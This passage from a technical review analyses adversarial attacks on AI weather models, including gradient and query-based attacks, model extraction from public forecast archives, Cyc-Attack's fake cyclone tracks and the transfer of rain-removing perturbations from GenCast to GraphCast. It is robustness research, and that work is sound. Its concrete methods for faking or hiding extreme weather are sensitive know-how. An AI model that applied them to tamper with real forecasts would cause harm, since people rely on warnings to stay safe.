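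Calculating singular vectors used to require an adjoint model, which few physics-based models had. *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models* (Hakim, 2026) notes that AI models now make adjoints available everywhere. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) calculated singular vectors without an adjoint. They started with random noise, ran the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather on it, and used the resulting changes to choose the next perturbations. After 96 perturbed forecasts, they calculated the singular vectors from the results. They repeated this daily for three months, perturbing wind and temperature north of 35 degrees.

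Their singular vectors grew from the first step, whereas random noise shrank sharply and took about four days to return to its original size. The leading patterns lay along the jet streams and, for temperature, near the surface, where a meteorologist would expect sensitivity. In a global test, the perturbations disappeared from the tropics, although nothing in the method excluded that region. This is decent evidence that at least some of Pangu-Weather's most sensitive directions are meteorological and not quirks of the network. But 96 forecasts can explore only a tiny part of a 13-million-variable space. Like an attack, the search gives a lower bound on the worst case, and it could easily have missed a stranger direction that grows faster.

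Comparisons with physics-based models complicate the objection further. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, shrank realistic errors in the starting state to 0.1% of their usual size and tracked how they grew. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between forecasts rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly around storms and rain. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast did, but the growth came from numerical noise spread across the map, and running the model on a different type of processor reduced it to about a fifth. After two days, the errors in all the models grew at similar rates.

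AI models therefore seem less sensitive than the atmosphere to very small ordinary errors, which may help them. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather separately. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version amplified tiny errors much as a physics-based model does, and its forecasts were useful for only two days. The researchers attribute the difference to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes, so a model learns the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather but not the rapid error growth they cause.

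Ignoring tiny, small-scale differences appears to be compatible with good forecasts of large-scale weather, and may be part of the reason for them, so insensitivity need not reduce accuracy. The argument that it does is much stronger for larger patterns such as the singular vectors, which a good model has to amplify. Selz and Craig think most AI models reproduce these patterns reasonably well, and cite a study by Baño-Medina and colleagues. According to *sensitivity fields* (2025), that study compared the gradients of FourCastNetv2 with sensitivities from a physics-based adjoint model for the storm Xynthia.

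A network could still be far too sensitive in a few directions. Averages over ordinary errors would barely show this, for the same reason that random noise reaches only a small fraction of W(ε) in the linear example.

### Sensitivity in excess of a physics model's

One way to answer the chaos objection is to count only the sensitivity that a physics-based model doesn't share. Mahendran and colleagues come close to this idea when they limit adversarial training to cases where a small change should not matter. Ueyama and colleagues draw a similar line between perturbations that reflect physically plausible variations and those that exploit artefacts of a model. Neither paper turns the distinction into a measurement, but one is easy to write down:

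X(ε) = max [D_AI(δ) − D_phys(δ)] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D_AI and D_phys are the damage that the same perturbation does in the AI model and in the physics-based one. To get a lower bound on X, a tester adds a perturbation from a white-box attack to the starting state of both models and calculates the difference between D_AI and D_phys. If both forecasts show the false storm, the attack has found a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, or at least one that two very different models share. If only the AI model's forecast shows it, the sensitivity is probably an artefact of that model.

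Attacking each model separately and subtracting the two worst cases could give a difference that is too high or too low, because each attack gives only a lower bound on that model's W. For example, a weak search on the physics-based model would make the AI model look worse than it is.

The GenCast results suggest the test is worth running. Large-scale forecast errors double in roughly a day, so a typical temperature change of 0.07°C, about the attack's full budget, would grow to about 0.3°C after two days, but the attack produced an average change of 24.6°C. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacker chose the fastest-growing pattern and concentrated its effect on one city, while the doubling time describes ordinary errors. A physics-based forecast from the same perturbed state would show how much of the difference remains in a fair comparison, but no one seems to have published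 one.

Such a test would have its own weaknesses. Physics-based models are imperfect, and AI models now beat them on many scores, so some of the AI model's apparent excess sensitivity could be real and missing from the physics-based model. The physics-based model's response also depends on its grid, and in Selz and Craig's experiments, coarser versions of the same model amplified tiny errors less. Finally, a perturbation computed for a neural network may break the balance between wind and pressure. A physics-based model would quickly shed that imbalance as waves, which might make the perturbation look harmless for reasons unrelated to the storm. Still, Selz and Craig consider conventional models the more reliable guide to how small errors grow.

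W(ε) remains the relevant number for people who rely on the forecast, because a false storm does the same harm whether or not the sensitivity behind it is real. X(ε) matters more to developers, who can try to train an artefact out of a network but can't remove a real sensitivity without making the forecasts worse.

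## Attackers who can only query or observe the model

An attacker without the weights can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one by changing the input and seeing how the forecast changes. Each forecast from an input the attacker chooses is one query. The main obstacle is getting enough queries, because a weather model's input is very large and weather centres run their models only a few times a day.

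### Estimating a gradient from forecasts

Changing one value at a time would take about five million queries for a single GenCast state on the one-degree grid. Random probes need far fewer. The attacker changes all the values at once along a random direction u, measures how the damage D changes, and repeats this for q directions. The estimate is the average of the directions, each weighted by the change it caused:

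ĝ = (1/q) Σ uᵢ · [D(s uᵢ) − D(0)] / s

Here s is a small step size and each uᵢ has length 1. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) replaces the true gradient in projected gradient descent with an estimate of this kind. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), such attacks cut the number of queries for images by two or three orders of magnitude.

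The estimate is useful to the extent that it points in the same direction as the true gradient g. In n dimensions, the squared length of g is divided among n perpendicular directions, and q of them chosen at random contain a share of q/n on average. The estimate recovers only that part of g. The cosine of its angle to g, or its alignment, is therefore about:

cos θ ≈ √(q/n)

Independent random probes overlap slightly. For these, a theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives a squared alignment of q/(n + q − 1), which is close to q/n when q is much smaller than n. The table applies q/n to five million input values. Its last column uses the linear example from the previous section, where r* is the budget a white-box attacker needs.

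| Queries | Alignment with the true gradient | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 71 r* |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 22 r* |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 7 r* |
| 450,000 | 0.30 | 3.3 r* |

Attacks on image classifiers can often succeed with poor alignment because their budget is many times what a white-box attack would need. The GenCast attack's full budget was only about 1.8 times the perturbation it needed for an extreme wind forecast, so a query attacker with that budget would need an alignment of about 0.57, which would take about 1.6 million queries. These figures are rough because they treat GenCast as linear and assume that the white-box attack found nearly the smallest perturbation possible. They also cover only one of GenCast's two input states.

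Randomness in the model makes the estimate even harder. In the linear example, a random probe as large as the GenCast attack's full budget would typically change the forecast wind by only 0.014 metres per second, compared with 30.7 for the attack. If repeated GenCast runs from the same input differed by 1 metre per second, the attacker would have to average more than 5,000 runs per probe to reduce the random error to the size of the effect. An outsider can't avoid this by fixing the random draws, as someone running the code can.

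### When the attacker sees only a yes or no

Some attackers see even less than a forecast value. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes a setting in which each query reveals only the predicted label. In weather forecasting, the equivalent attacker would learn only whether a centre has issued a storm warning.

A decision-based attack begins with a perturbation large enough to trigger the false warning, for example one that blends in the atmosphere from a stormy day. The attacker shrinks it until the warning is just about to disappear, then tries small random changes around that point. The attacker multiplies each change by +1 if the warning remains or −1 if it disappears, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. The attacker then takes a step along this estimate, shrinks the perturbation again and repeats.

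With normally distributed probes, an attacker who sees only the sign still gets √(2/π), or about 80%, of the alignment that the full values would give. Using 1.6 times as many probes makes up the difference, which means about 700,000 probes for an alignment of 0.3. The attacker also needs further queries to find the boundary.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) presents one of a family of attacks that search over directions. For each direction u, let R(u) be the distance the attacker must move the input along u before the model's decision changes. The attacker tries to minimize R(u), whose minimum over all directions is the robust radius r*. A decision-based attacker therefore seeks the same quantity as a white-box attacker, but with much less information per step.

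These methods suit a model that the attacker can run privately. Against a live forecast, the early queries would be useless for a stealthy attack because they involve large, obvious changes to the atmosphere.

### Saving queries with a surrogate or a smaller search

A surrogate model can supply a direction to start from. Cheng and colleagues bias their random probes towards the surrogate's gradient, and the strength of the bias depends on α, the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the target's. The attacker can estimate α from one query along the surrogate's gradient, which measures how strongly the target responds in that direction, and a few random probes, which give the approximate length of the target's gradient.

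Their formula for the best bias includes a cut-off. The attacker should drop the random probes and use the surrogate's gradient alone if:

α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (n + 2q − 2)

For 1,000 queries and five million values, the cut-off is α = 0.02, an angle of 88.9°. The surrogate's gradient could therefore be almost perpendicular to the target's and still be more useful than 1,000 random probes. The same number of queries on an image with 270,000 values would raise the cut-off to 0.086, so queries help more there.

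*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* combines several surrogates. The method needs only the sign of each random probe's effect, because the probes all have similar alignments with the true gradient. It measures the surrogates' effects more precisely because surrogates can differ widely in quality. An attacker with several public weather models could use this approach to find which one best matches a closed model.

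Searching in fewer dimensions also saves queries. An attacker who perturbs only wind and temperature at GenCast's 13 pressure levels, within a box of 20 by 20 degrees, has about 15,600 values to search. With 1,000 queries, the attacker gets an alignment of 0.25 with the part of the gradient inside the box. If the box contains half the gradient's squared length, the alignment with the whole gradient is about 0.18, nearly 13 times that of a global search. The benefit disappears if the attacker picks the wrong box, but a meteorologist who knows where the weather over the target city comes from would probably choose fairly well.

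An attacker can reduce the number of dimensions further by searching only smooth patterns. Winkler and Denhard calculated singular vectors for Pangu-Weather from only 96 perturbed forecasts and never used the model's gradient, so theirs was in effect a query method. But they looked for patterns that grew quickly overall, and an attacker who wants the model to forecast a storm over one city may need a less obvious pattern.

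### Why a live query attack would take more than 500 days

Imgrund and colleagues consider black-box attacks on weather models impractical because they would take too long. They describe 1,000 queries as the very low end of what such attacks usually need. A model that runs every 12 hours allows two queries a day, so 1,000 queries would take 500 days.

At two runs a day, 1,000 probes would take 500 days. ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day, which would halve that to 250. Searching in fewer dimensions could reduce the time further if the attacker could keep querying the same starting state. But the atmosphere changes between runs, which changes the gradient, so 1,000 runs would give the attacker only one probe of each of 1,000 different gradients.

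Even that single probe would be incomplete, because the estimate compares forecasts from the altered and original inputs, and the centre runs only the altered one. An attacker could use the previous forecast or another model's forecast for comparison, but those differ from the altered forecast by far more than the effect of a small probe. The centre would probably also replace the model at least once in that time. Every query is also an act of tampering that someone could notice.

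The 500-day figure therefore understates how hard a live attack is. It doesn't apply to a public checkpoint, which anyone can query offline from the same starting state as often as they like. At a minute per forecast, 450,000 queries would take about ten months on one chip, or three days on a hundred. Such querying is rarely necessary, because anyone with the checkpoint can also compute the exact gradient. The main exception is when a tester suspects that gradient masking has weakened a white-box attack.

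The limit on queries matters most for closed models. If a company let customers run its closed model on their own atmospheric states, that limit would largely disappear, and the company would have to cap the number of queries, as *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* says many cloud services already do.

### One perturbation for many days

Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a black-box attacker would probably need a universal perturbation, one that keeps working as the weather changes. In symbols, the attacker looks for a single δ that solves:

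maximise E_x[D(δ; x)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The average E_x is taken over many starting states x. To a first approximation, the best universal perturbation points along the average of their gradients, so it works well only if the gradients point in similar directions. Suppose they all have the same length and the cosine between any two is ρ. The cosine between the average gradient and the gradient for any particular day is then √ρ. If ρ is 0.01, that cosine is 0.1 and the attacker needs ten times the white-box budget.

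ρ may well be low, because the weather over London in two days depends on the jet stream and nearby storms, whose positions change from week to week. An attacker could improve the odds by preparing separate perturbations for common weather patterns and waiting for one of those patterns to occur. None of the attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet or GraphCast described so far tested a universal perturbation, so the value of ρ is unknown.

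Finding a universal perturbation through live queries would be nearly hopeless. Each probe measures a different day's gradient, so only the part common to all days builds up. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 global probes would give an expected alignment with a new day's gradient of ρ√(q/n), or about 0.00014. A random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.0004, though with an unpredictable sign. The attacker would do better to compute the perturbation on a surrogate.

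### Copying a model from its published forecasts

An attacker can obtain such a surrogate through model extraction, by collecting the target's inputs and outputs and training a network to reproduce them. The attacker then uses the copy's gradient. Imgrund and colleagues consider this more feasible than a direct black-box attack if the attacker regularly sees the target's forecasts. But they expect it to be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs, which depend on the actual weather, and has to wait for new ones.

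Public archives weaken that argument. ECMWF and NOAA publish analyses as well as forecasts, and an attacker can download past ones all at once. Each forecast also provides many training examples, because every step of a ten-day forecast from a model like GraphCast shows how the same network uses two consecutive states to predict the next one. Four forecasts a day, with forty steps each, provide 58,400 examples a year, compared with about 57,000 six-hourly states in the 39 years of ERA5 data behind GraphCast.

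Ensembles may provide another shortcut. If a centre publishes the slightly different starting state of each member, an observer can see how small changes in the input relate to changes in the forecast without tampering with the data. A 50-member ensemble run four times a day would give 1,000 pairs of input and forecast changes in five days, but these pairs cluster around a few states, and the input changes lie only in directions the centre chose. Meteorologists already use ensembles this way to estimate what a forecast is sensitive to.

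The attacker wouldn't have to train the copy from scratch. For AIGFS 1.1, they could fine-tune GraphCast or NOAA's earlier public weights to reproduce the published forecasts, which would bring the copy closer to the operational model even if NOAA revealed nothing about how it trained that model.

The size of the archives suggests that extraction could be quick, but no study covered here has copied an operational weather model from its published forecasts and then used the copy to attack the original. The archive may also lack some of the model's variables or levels, and rounding removes fine detail. More importantly, the archive contains mostly ordinary weather. A copy can reproduce the target's forecasts from ordinary states very closely and still respond differently to a perturbation unlike anything in the archive. Chosen inputs would help with this problem, so the concern about control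 over the inputs remains valid even though the time estimate looks too pessimistic.

Archives help an attacker least against the commercial products that Mahendran and colleagues single out as worth stealing. If a company publishes only city temperatures or a wind power forecast, the attacker sees neither the model's full input nor its full output. The attacker might imitate the final product well without learning much about how the underlying model responds to atmospheric conditions.

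### What the attacker knows in Cyc-Attack

In Cyc-Attack, the black box is the last step of the forecasting chain, TempestExtremes, which searches GraphCast's forecasts for tropical cyclones. Deng and colleagues argue that a cyclone track is a more natural goal for an attacker than particular pressure and wind values, and that specifying a track requires less knowledge of meteorology.

Their experiments involve two attackers with different powers:

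- The downstream attacker changes the forecast after GraphCast has produced it. This attacker needs the finished forecast and a surrogate for TempestExtremes, but not GraphCast's weights.
- The end-to-end attacker changes GraphCast's two input states. This attacker knows those states and has the complete checkpoint, a one-degree version with 13 pressure levels.

In both cases, the attacker can run TempestExtremes and see the tracks it produces, but gets no gradient from it. The program uses fixed rules to find local minima in sea-level pressure beneath a warm core. It joins these minima into a track if the storm lasts long enough, has strong enough winds and doesn't jump too far between steps. A tiny change in pressure usually changes none of these yes-or-no decisions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

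TempestExtremes is a black box only in a limited sense, because it is open source and the paper lists its rules and thresholds. The surrogate also receives the same four inputs as the program: sea-level pressure, wind speed, elevation and the thickness of an atmospheric layer, which indicates a warm core. An attacker could probably rewrite the rules in a smooth form and compute gradients without training a surrogate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone could copy a secret weather model, which is far more complex and can't be run at will by an outsider.

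### Training a surrogate for the cyclone detector

The surrogate is DeepLabV3+, a network designed to divide images into regions. For each grid point, it gives the probability P that the point belongs to a cyclone. Deng and colleagues trained it to reproduce TempestExtremes' detections.

Cyclones are so rare that ordinary training would work badly. The 684 global maps used to test the surrogate contained 578 cyclone points and 41.7 million other points. A network that never reported a cyclone would be right more than 99.998% of the time. The researchers therefore used a form of focal loss, which gives less weight to points the network already classifies well. With Z for the correct label, the loss is:

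loss = −Σ [(1 − P)² Z log P + P² (1 − Z) log(1 − P)]

At an empty point where the surrogate gives a probability of 0.01, the factor P² is only 0.0001. At a real cyclone point that it nearly misses, with P = 0.1, the factor (1 − P)² is 0.81. Millions of easy points therefore can't outweigh the few cyclones.

With focal loss alone, the surrogate predicted cyclones all over the map. To prevent this, the researchers used kernel dilation, which turns each cyclone point into a small blurred disc. A point at distance d from the centre gets the label exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the blur, and points beyond a chosen radius get zero. Where two discs overlap, the higher label applies. The table shows how the radius affected the surrogate. The number of false points is calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

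| Radius in grid points | Cyclone points found | False points per map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no dilation) | 99.0% | about 410 |
| 1 | 58.7% | about 6 |
| 2 | 81.3% | about 12 |
| 3 | 93.1% | about 43 |
| 5 | 93.9% | about 85 |

The researchers chose a radius of 2 as a compromise. At that radius, the surrogate still misses nearly a fifth of the cyclone points and marks about a dozen false ones per map, while the average map has fewer than one real cyclone point.

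### Correcting for the surrogate's mistakes

The attacker replaces the correct label Z with the desired track, dilated with a radius of 1, then follows the surrogate's gradient to change the weather fields. An error in the surrogate can stop the attack too early. Suppose the attacker wants a cyclone at a point where TempestExtremes finds none, but the surrogate already gives a cyclone probability of 0.9. The focal loss multiplies that point's contribution by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, so the attack barely changes the weather there.

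Deng and colleagues correct for this with a calibration mask. They run both detectors on the original forecast and mark the points where the surrogate's output wrongly matches the attacker's target. At those points they change the exponent in the loss from 2 to 0, which removes the reduction and makes the contribution in this example 100 times larger. The surrogate is still wrong there, but the attack continues to optimize those points so that TempestExtremes' output may eventually match the target too.

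Dilation during the attack also gives TempestExtremes more candidate points to connect, which can produce an implausible zigzag track. The attack therefore takes smaller steps far from the original and desired tracks and penalises changes there.

The end-to-end attack searches for inputs that make GraphCast's forecast resemble the altered forecast from the downstream attack and also make the surrogate output the desired track. Both goals are necessary. In the researchers' tests, using only the surrogate's output removed the original track but didn't create the new one, while matching only the altered forecast created part of the new track but didn't fully remove the original.

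### How often Cyc-Attack worked

The larger dataset, TC1, started with 285 cyclone cases. TempestExtremes found tracks in GraphCast's forecasts for 149 of them, and the researchers made a false target track for each. TC2 contains the ten major storms from the end-to-end experiment described earlier. Each false track starts where the original does and covers the same distance at each step, but gradually turns away from it.

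Three of the competing attacks also follow the surrogate's gradient: ALA, an attack on wind power forecasts called TAAOWPF, and a version of the GenCast attack by Imgrund and colleagues, listed as AOWF. The fourth, RGE, estimates the gradient from random queries. The detection rate is the share of false tracks that TempestExtremes detected, counting a track if at least half its points matched. A false alarm is a detected track that shares only its starting point with the target. The table gives the results for the downstream attack.

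| Attack | Detection rate, TC1 | False alarms, TC1 | Detection rate, TC2 | False alarms, TC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 55.7% | 5.4% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| ALA | 32.0% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 59.3% |
| AOWF | 29.8% | 15.3% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| TAAOWPF | 10.4% | 59.9% | 2.1% | 88.0% |
| RGE | Not run | Not run | 0% | 100% |

Cyc-Attack clearly outperforms ALA, although its lower false-alarm rate on TC1 is not statistically significant. Both of its main additions matter, since its detection rate on TC2 fell from 75% to 50% without target dilation and to 3% without distance weighting. The comparison with AOWF doesn't show whether Cyc-Attack is better than the original GenCast attack, because it used only that attack's step-size schedule, applied to a different problem.

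The downstream attack could change each value by up to ten standard deviations. Three standard anomaly detectors caught 84 to 87% of its altered forecasts, so a user who checked incoming forecasts would have a good chance of noticing. The end-to-end attack had a tighter limit and a lower detection rate of 65%. Its false-alarm rate rose to 24%, compared with 64% for ALA. The drop is partly because GraphCast can't produce every altered forecast that the downstream attacker can write directly.

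The paper gives no figure for the number of queries saved. The researchers avoided estimating gradients through queries because they considered it too demanding for weather data, and RGE's failure supports that choice. After about an hour and a half on the ten TC2 cases, RGE showed no clear sign of converging, while the other attacks converged, taking about three seconds per step. The paper states that every method used the DeepLabV3+ surrogate, so it is unclear whether RGE queried TempestExtremes at all.

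The surrogate took about six hours to prepare, including the search for good training settings. After that, a downstream attack took about two minutes per target and an end-to-end attack about nine minutes, on a single graphics processor. The attacker still needs TempestExtremes to label the training data, build the calibration mask and check the final track, but the optimisation steps do not query it.

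## Carrying an attack from GenCast to GraphCast

Ueyama and colleagues computed perturbations on GenCast and added them to GraphCast's input to test whether they also work on a second global weather model. They aimed to reduce heavy rain, and included the GenCast attack by Imgrund and colleagues only for comparison. They reasoned that a perturbation that works on only one model probably exploits that model and would have little effect on real weather.

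### Removing rain from 219 events

The researchers started with cases from 2022 in which 12-hour rainfall over land was at least about 67 millimetres above normal. They merged cases that lay within 48 hours and 300 kilometres of each other, then dropped any that GenCast failed to predict one step ahead, which left 219 events. Each target region extended two degrees in every direction from the point of extreme rain.

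GenCast first forecast the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. The researchers perturbed that state and used it, together with the unaltered current state, to forecast the rain over the following 12 hours. The 12-hour delay represents the time a real intervention would take to set up. They allowed changes only to temperature and horizontal wind. They excluded humidity because they have in mind interventions over the open ocean, where evaporation would soon replace any moisture removed.

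The attack used 50 optimisation steps and a budget of 0.07 in normalised units. The original attack was less restricted because it could alter both input states and all their variables.

### Steering GenCast instead of editing its output

GenCast refines its random noise, here over 20 steps, into a scaled difference Z between the current state and the next one:

X(t+1) = X(t) + S Z

S converts the scaled difference back into physical units. The attack waits until GenCast has finished and then edits the values of X(t+1) directly. Ueyama and colleagues' own method, guided diffusion sampling, intervenes during the refinement. At step i the network has an estimate Ẑᵢ of the finished difference. The method calculates how the average rain R in the target region would respond to a change in this estimate, and shifts the estimate towards less rain:

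Z̃ᵢ = Ẑᵢ − λ ∇R

The guidance scale λ sets the strength of the shift. GenCast then continues refining from the altered estimate, so it can still correct features that don't resemble the weather it was trained on. The perturbation δ is the difference between the states GenCast produces with and without guidance.

Guidance has no fixed budget, but its perturbations were smaller than the attack's at every guidance scale tested. It was also faster, taking 8.4 seconds per event compared with 14.1 for the attack.

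### How much of the effect carried over

The researchers then added each perturbation to the same state in GraphCast, ran two six-hour steps and added up the rain. The table shows the average share of rain removed from the target region, and the share of extreme grid points that fell below the 67-millimetre threshold.

| Perturbation | Rain removed, GenCast | Rain removed, GraphCast | Extreme points removed, GenCast | Extreme points removed, GraphCast |
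|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 94.9% | 47.7% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Guided, λ = 1,000 | 31.4% | 15.2% | 78.2% | 42.5% |
| Guided, λ = 2,500 | 54.1% | 29.7% | 94.2% | 67.3% |
| Guided, λ = 5,000 | 72.0% | 43.4% | 99.7% | 80.8% |
| Guided, λ = 7,500 | 80.3% | 51.2% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Guided, λ = 10,000 | 84.8% | 56.1% | 100% | 88.8% |

The attack removed the most rain from GenCast's forecasts, but only half of that effect carried over to GraphCast. The strongest guidance kept 66% of its effect and removed more rain from GraphCast's forecasts than the attack did. The weakest guidance kept 48%, slightly less than the attack, so guided perturbations don't always transfer better on this measure.

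That measure is misleading, however, because no perturbation can remove more than 100% of the rain. An attack that already removes 95% of the rain from GenCast's forecast can remove at most 5 percentage points more. Counting how many times the rain halves avoids this limit. Removing 50% of the rain is one halving and removing 75% is two, so removing a share r is −log₂(1 − r) halvings.

By this count, the attack achieved 4.3 halvings on GenCast and 0.94 on GraphCast, keeping 22% of its effect. The guided perturbations kept 44 to 45% at all five guidance scales, so they transferred about twice as well. This supports the researchers' conclusion more clearly than their own percentages do, although the calculation is only approximate because it uses averages over all the events.

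The figures for extreme points overstate how easily the attack transferred. The weakest guidance removed only 15% of GraphCast's rain but pushed 43% of its extreme points below the threshold, so many of those points must have been only just above it. Even so, with stronger guidance the attack removed four-fifths of GraphCast's extreme points without using GraphCast's gradient. That would be a considerable success for someone trying to hide a flood from a model whose weights they don't have.

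Both methods reduced the rain in GraphCast's forecasts for examples from India and Brazil. But in a Japanese example, where a typhoon brought the rain, the attack had too little effect and guidance removed only part of the rain. Ueyama and colleagues note that AI models differ in how they forecast typhoon rain even on unaltered input.

The attack had much smaller side effects on GraphCast than on GenCast. Outside the target regions, it changed GenCast's rainfall by 1.6 millimetres (root mean square) and GraphCast's by 0.19, about the same as the strongest guidance. The widespread changes may have been specific to GenCast, or they may have come from its random noise, if the original and attacked forecasts used different noise samples.

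### Quirks of one model or sensitivities of the weather

Ueyama and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits artefacts of GenCast, whereas guidance keeps the altered state close to the range of weather that GenCast has learned. Two other tests support this conclusion. The attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, while guidance concentrated its changes at low and middle levels, where heavy rain of this kind mainly forms. The attack also moved GenCast's internal representation of the weather further from the one produced by real weather data than guidance did.

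The test of internal representations favours guidance by design, because GenCast itself produces the guided state. The GraphCast test is fairer, but it can't separate a real sensitivity of the atmosphere from a quirk that both models share. If closeness to real weather alone explained the transfer, weaker guidance should have transferred better, because stronger guidance moved GenCast's internal representation further from real weather. But the share of the attack's effect that carried over to GraphCast hardly changed over a tenfold range of guidance strength λ, so the pattern of the perturbation seems to matter more than its size.

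Ueyama and colleagues say that a physics-based model would provide a more rigorous test. They didn't attempt that test, partly because an unbalanced perturbation may quickly die away.

In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with a different AI model, FuXi. For each of 12 typhoons, they followed FuXi's gradient for up to 200 iterations to find the perturbation to temperature and wind that would most alter the forecast around the storm five days later. They then added the same perturbation to WRF, a physics-based regional model. Typhoon Chanthu's predicted track moved by more than 1,400 kilometres in both models. For all 12 typhoons, the perturbations had more effect than random noise of the same size in both models.

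Direct optimisation of the input can therefore find sensitivities that a physics-based model shares. Pu and colleagues' design probably helped. They removed patterns smaller than about 200 kilometres from the gradient, which may have filtered out many sensitivities specific to FuXi. They also sought the largest possible change rather than a particular kind of weather, and their perturbations were about as large as the estimated error in a real analysis. The GenCast attack needs only a few per cent of the typical error in a 12-hour forecast. When Pu and colleagues cut the perturbation energy for Chanthu to a quarter, the track moved by less than 400 kilometres.

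### Which way the GraphCast test is biased

The experiment has no white-box attack on GraphCast for comparison. In the linear example used earlier, let g be GenCast's gradient, h GraphCast's gradient and θ the angle between them. A perturbation along g then has this relative effect:

effect on GraphCast / effect on GenCast = (|h| / |g|) cos θ

A ratio of 0.22 could mean that the two models' gradients point in quite different directions, or that the directions are fairly close but GraphCast's rain forecast responds less to any change. Computing an attack on GraphCast itself would give |h| and distinguish between these explanations. Without it, the test measures how much of the effect survived the transfer, but not how much weaker the attack is for lack of access to GraphCast's weights.

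The original attack would probably affect GraphCast more than this restricted version does. The restrictions made little difference on GenCast, where the attack still removed nearly all the rain, but an attack that could also change humidity and the second input state might have removed more of GraphCast's rain. It's less clear how the share of the effect that carries over would change, because the attacker might use the extra freedom to exploit GenCast more precisely.

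The result also underestimates what an attacker could do, because the researchers used only one surrogate model and did not optimize the perturbations to work on other models. Their attack does include momentum, though, which researchers working on image classifiers introduced partly to improve transfer.

GenCast and GraphCast are closely related, which should help an attack transfer from one to the other. Both are Google DeepMind models trained on ERA5, and both process the weather on a mesh covering the globe. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, the versions compared there also have the same output variables and 13 pressure levels. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series models, recommends a surrogate trained on the target's own data and, ideally, with a similar architecture. GenCast nearly fits that description for GraphCast,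 so a perturbation made on GenCast would probably transfer better to GraphCast than to another developer's model.

The choice of goal probably also makes transfer look easier than it generally is. In the Cyc-Attack experiments, removing a storm from GraphCast's forecast was easier than moving it far away. Creating extreme rain in a second model's forecast may likewise be harder than removing it.

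GraphCast is designed to take two states six hours apart, but Ueyama and colleagues gave it the GenCast pair, which are 12 hours apart. GraphCast could therefore misestimate how fast the weather was changing. The mismatch affected the attack and guidance alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but it makes the absolute figures less reliable.

Changing only temperature and wind may also have weakened both kinds of perturbation. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a forecast and checked whether each model also corrected its other variables. The graph-based model had the most trouble and became unstable in one setting. If GraphCast passes changes in temperature and wind on to the other variables poorly, that alone would make both kinds of perturbation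 somewhat less effective.

### What makes attacks on image classifiers transfer

Researchers have studied transfer attacks much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on weather models. The results suggest what someone attacking a weather model might try, but they come from a different domain, where any wrong label may count as success.

One common method uses several surrogates. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on all of them, in the hope that it will also work on a model that wasn't included:

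minimise Σⱼ Lⱼ(Fⱼ(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The linear example shows why this helps and why the benefit is limited. Suppose the gradients of all the models have the same length and the cosine between any two is ρ. The average gradient of m surrogates then has this alignment with the target's:

cos θ = ρ √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

For ρ = 0.2, one surrogate gives an alignment of 0.2 and five give 0.33. Adding more surrogates can't raise the alignment above √ρ, about 0.45, because each model has sensitivities the others don't share.

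Attacks can transfer better from surrogates that have undergone adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 image classifiers on perturbed images and tested how well attacks transferred between some of these and ordinary classifiers. The table shows how often the target still classified the attacked images correctly, so a lower figure means better transfer.

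| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to the features the classifiers use. Ordinary classifiers relied heavily on fine textures, which differ from model to model. Adversarially trained classifiers relied more on the shapes of objects, such as an animal's head and legs, and an attack on those features affects other models too. Ueyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for guidance. Attacks also transferred well between closely related ordinary classifiers, which is another reason to expect GenCast and GraphCast to be a favourable pair for transfer.

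*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that attacks transferred less often under a stricter limit. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, whereas Awad and colleagues allowed 16. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time against an ordinary classifier but only 2.2% against an adversarially trained one. Using adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by 6.5 percentage points on average. For BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights through queries, the success rate against the most robust targets rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

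Weather models are more like Awad and colleagues' ordinarily trained targets, since adversarial training at full scale would be very expensive. Against those targets, an adversarially trained surrogate lowered accuracy by only about six points. An attacker would also have to train that surrogate, because the well-known public weather checkpoints don't come in adversarially trained versions.

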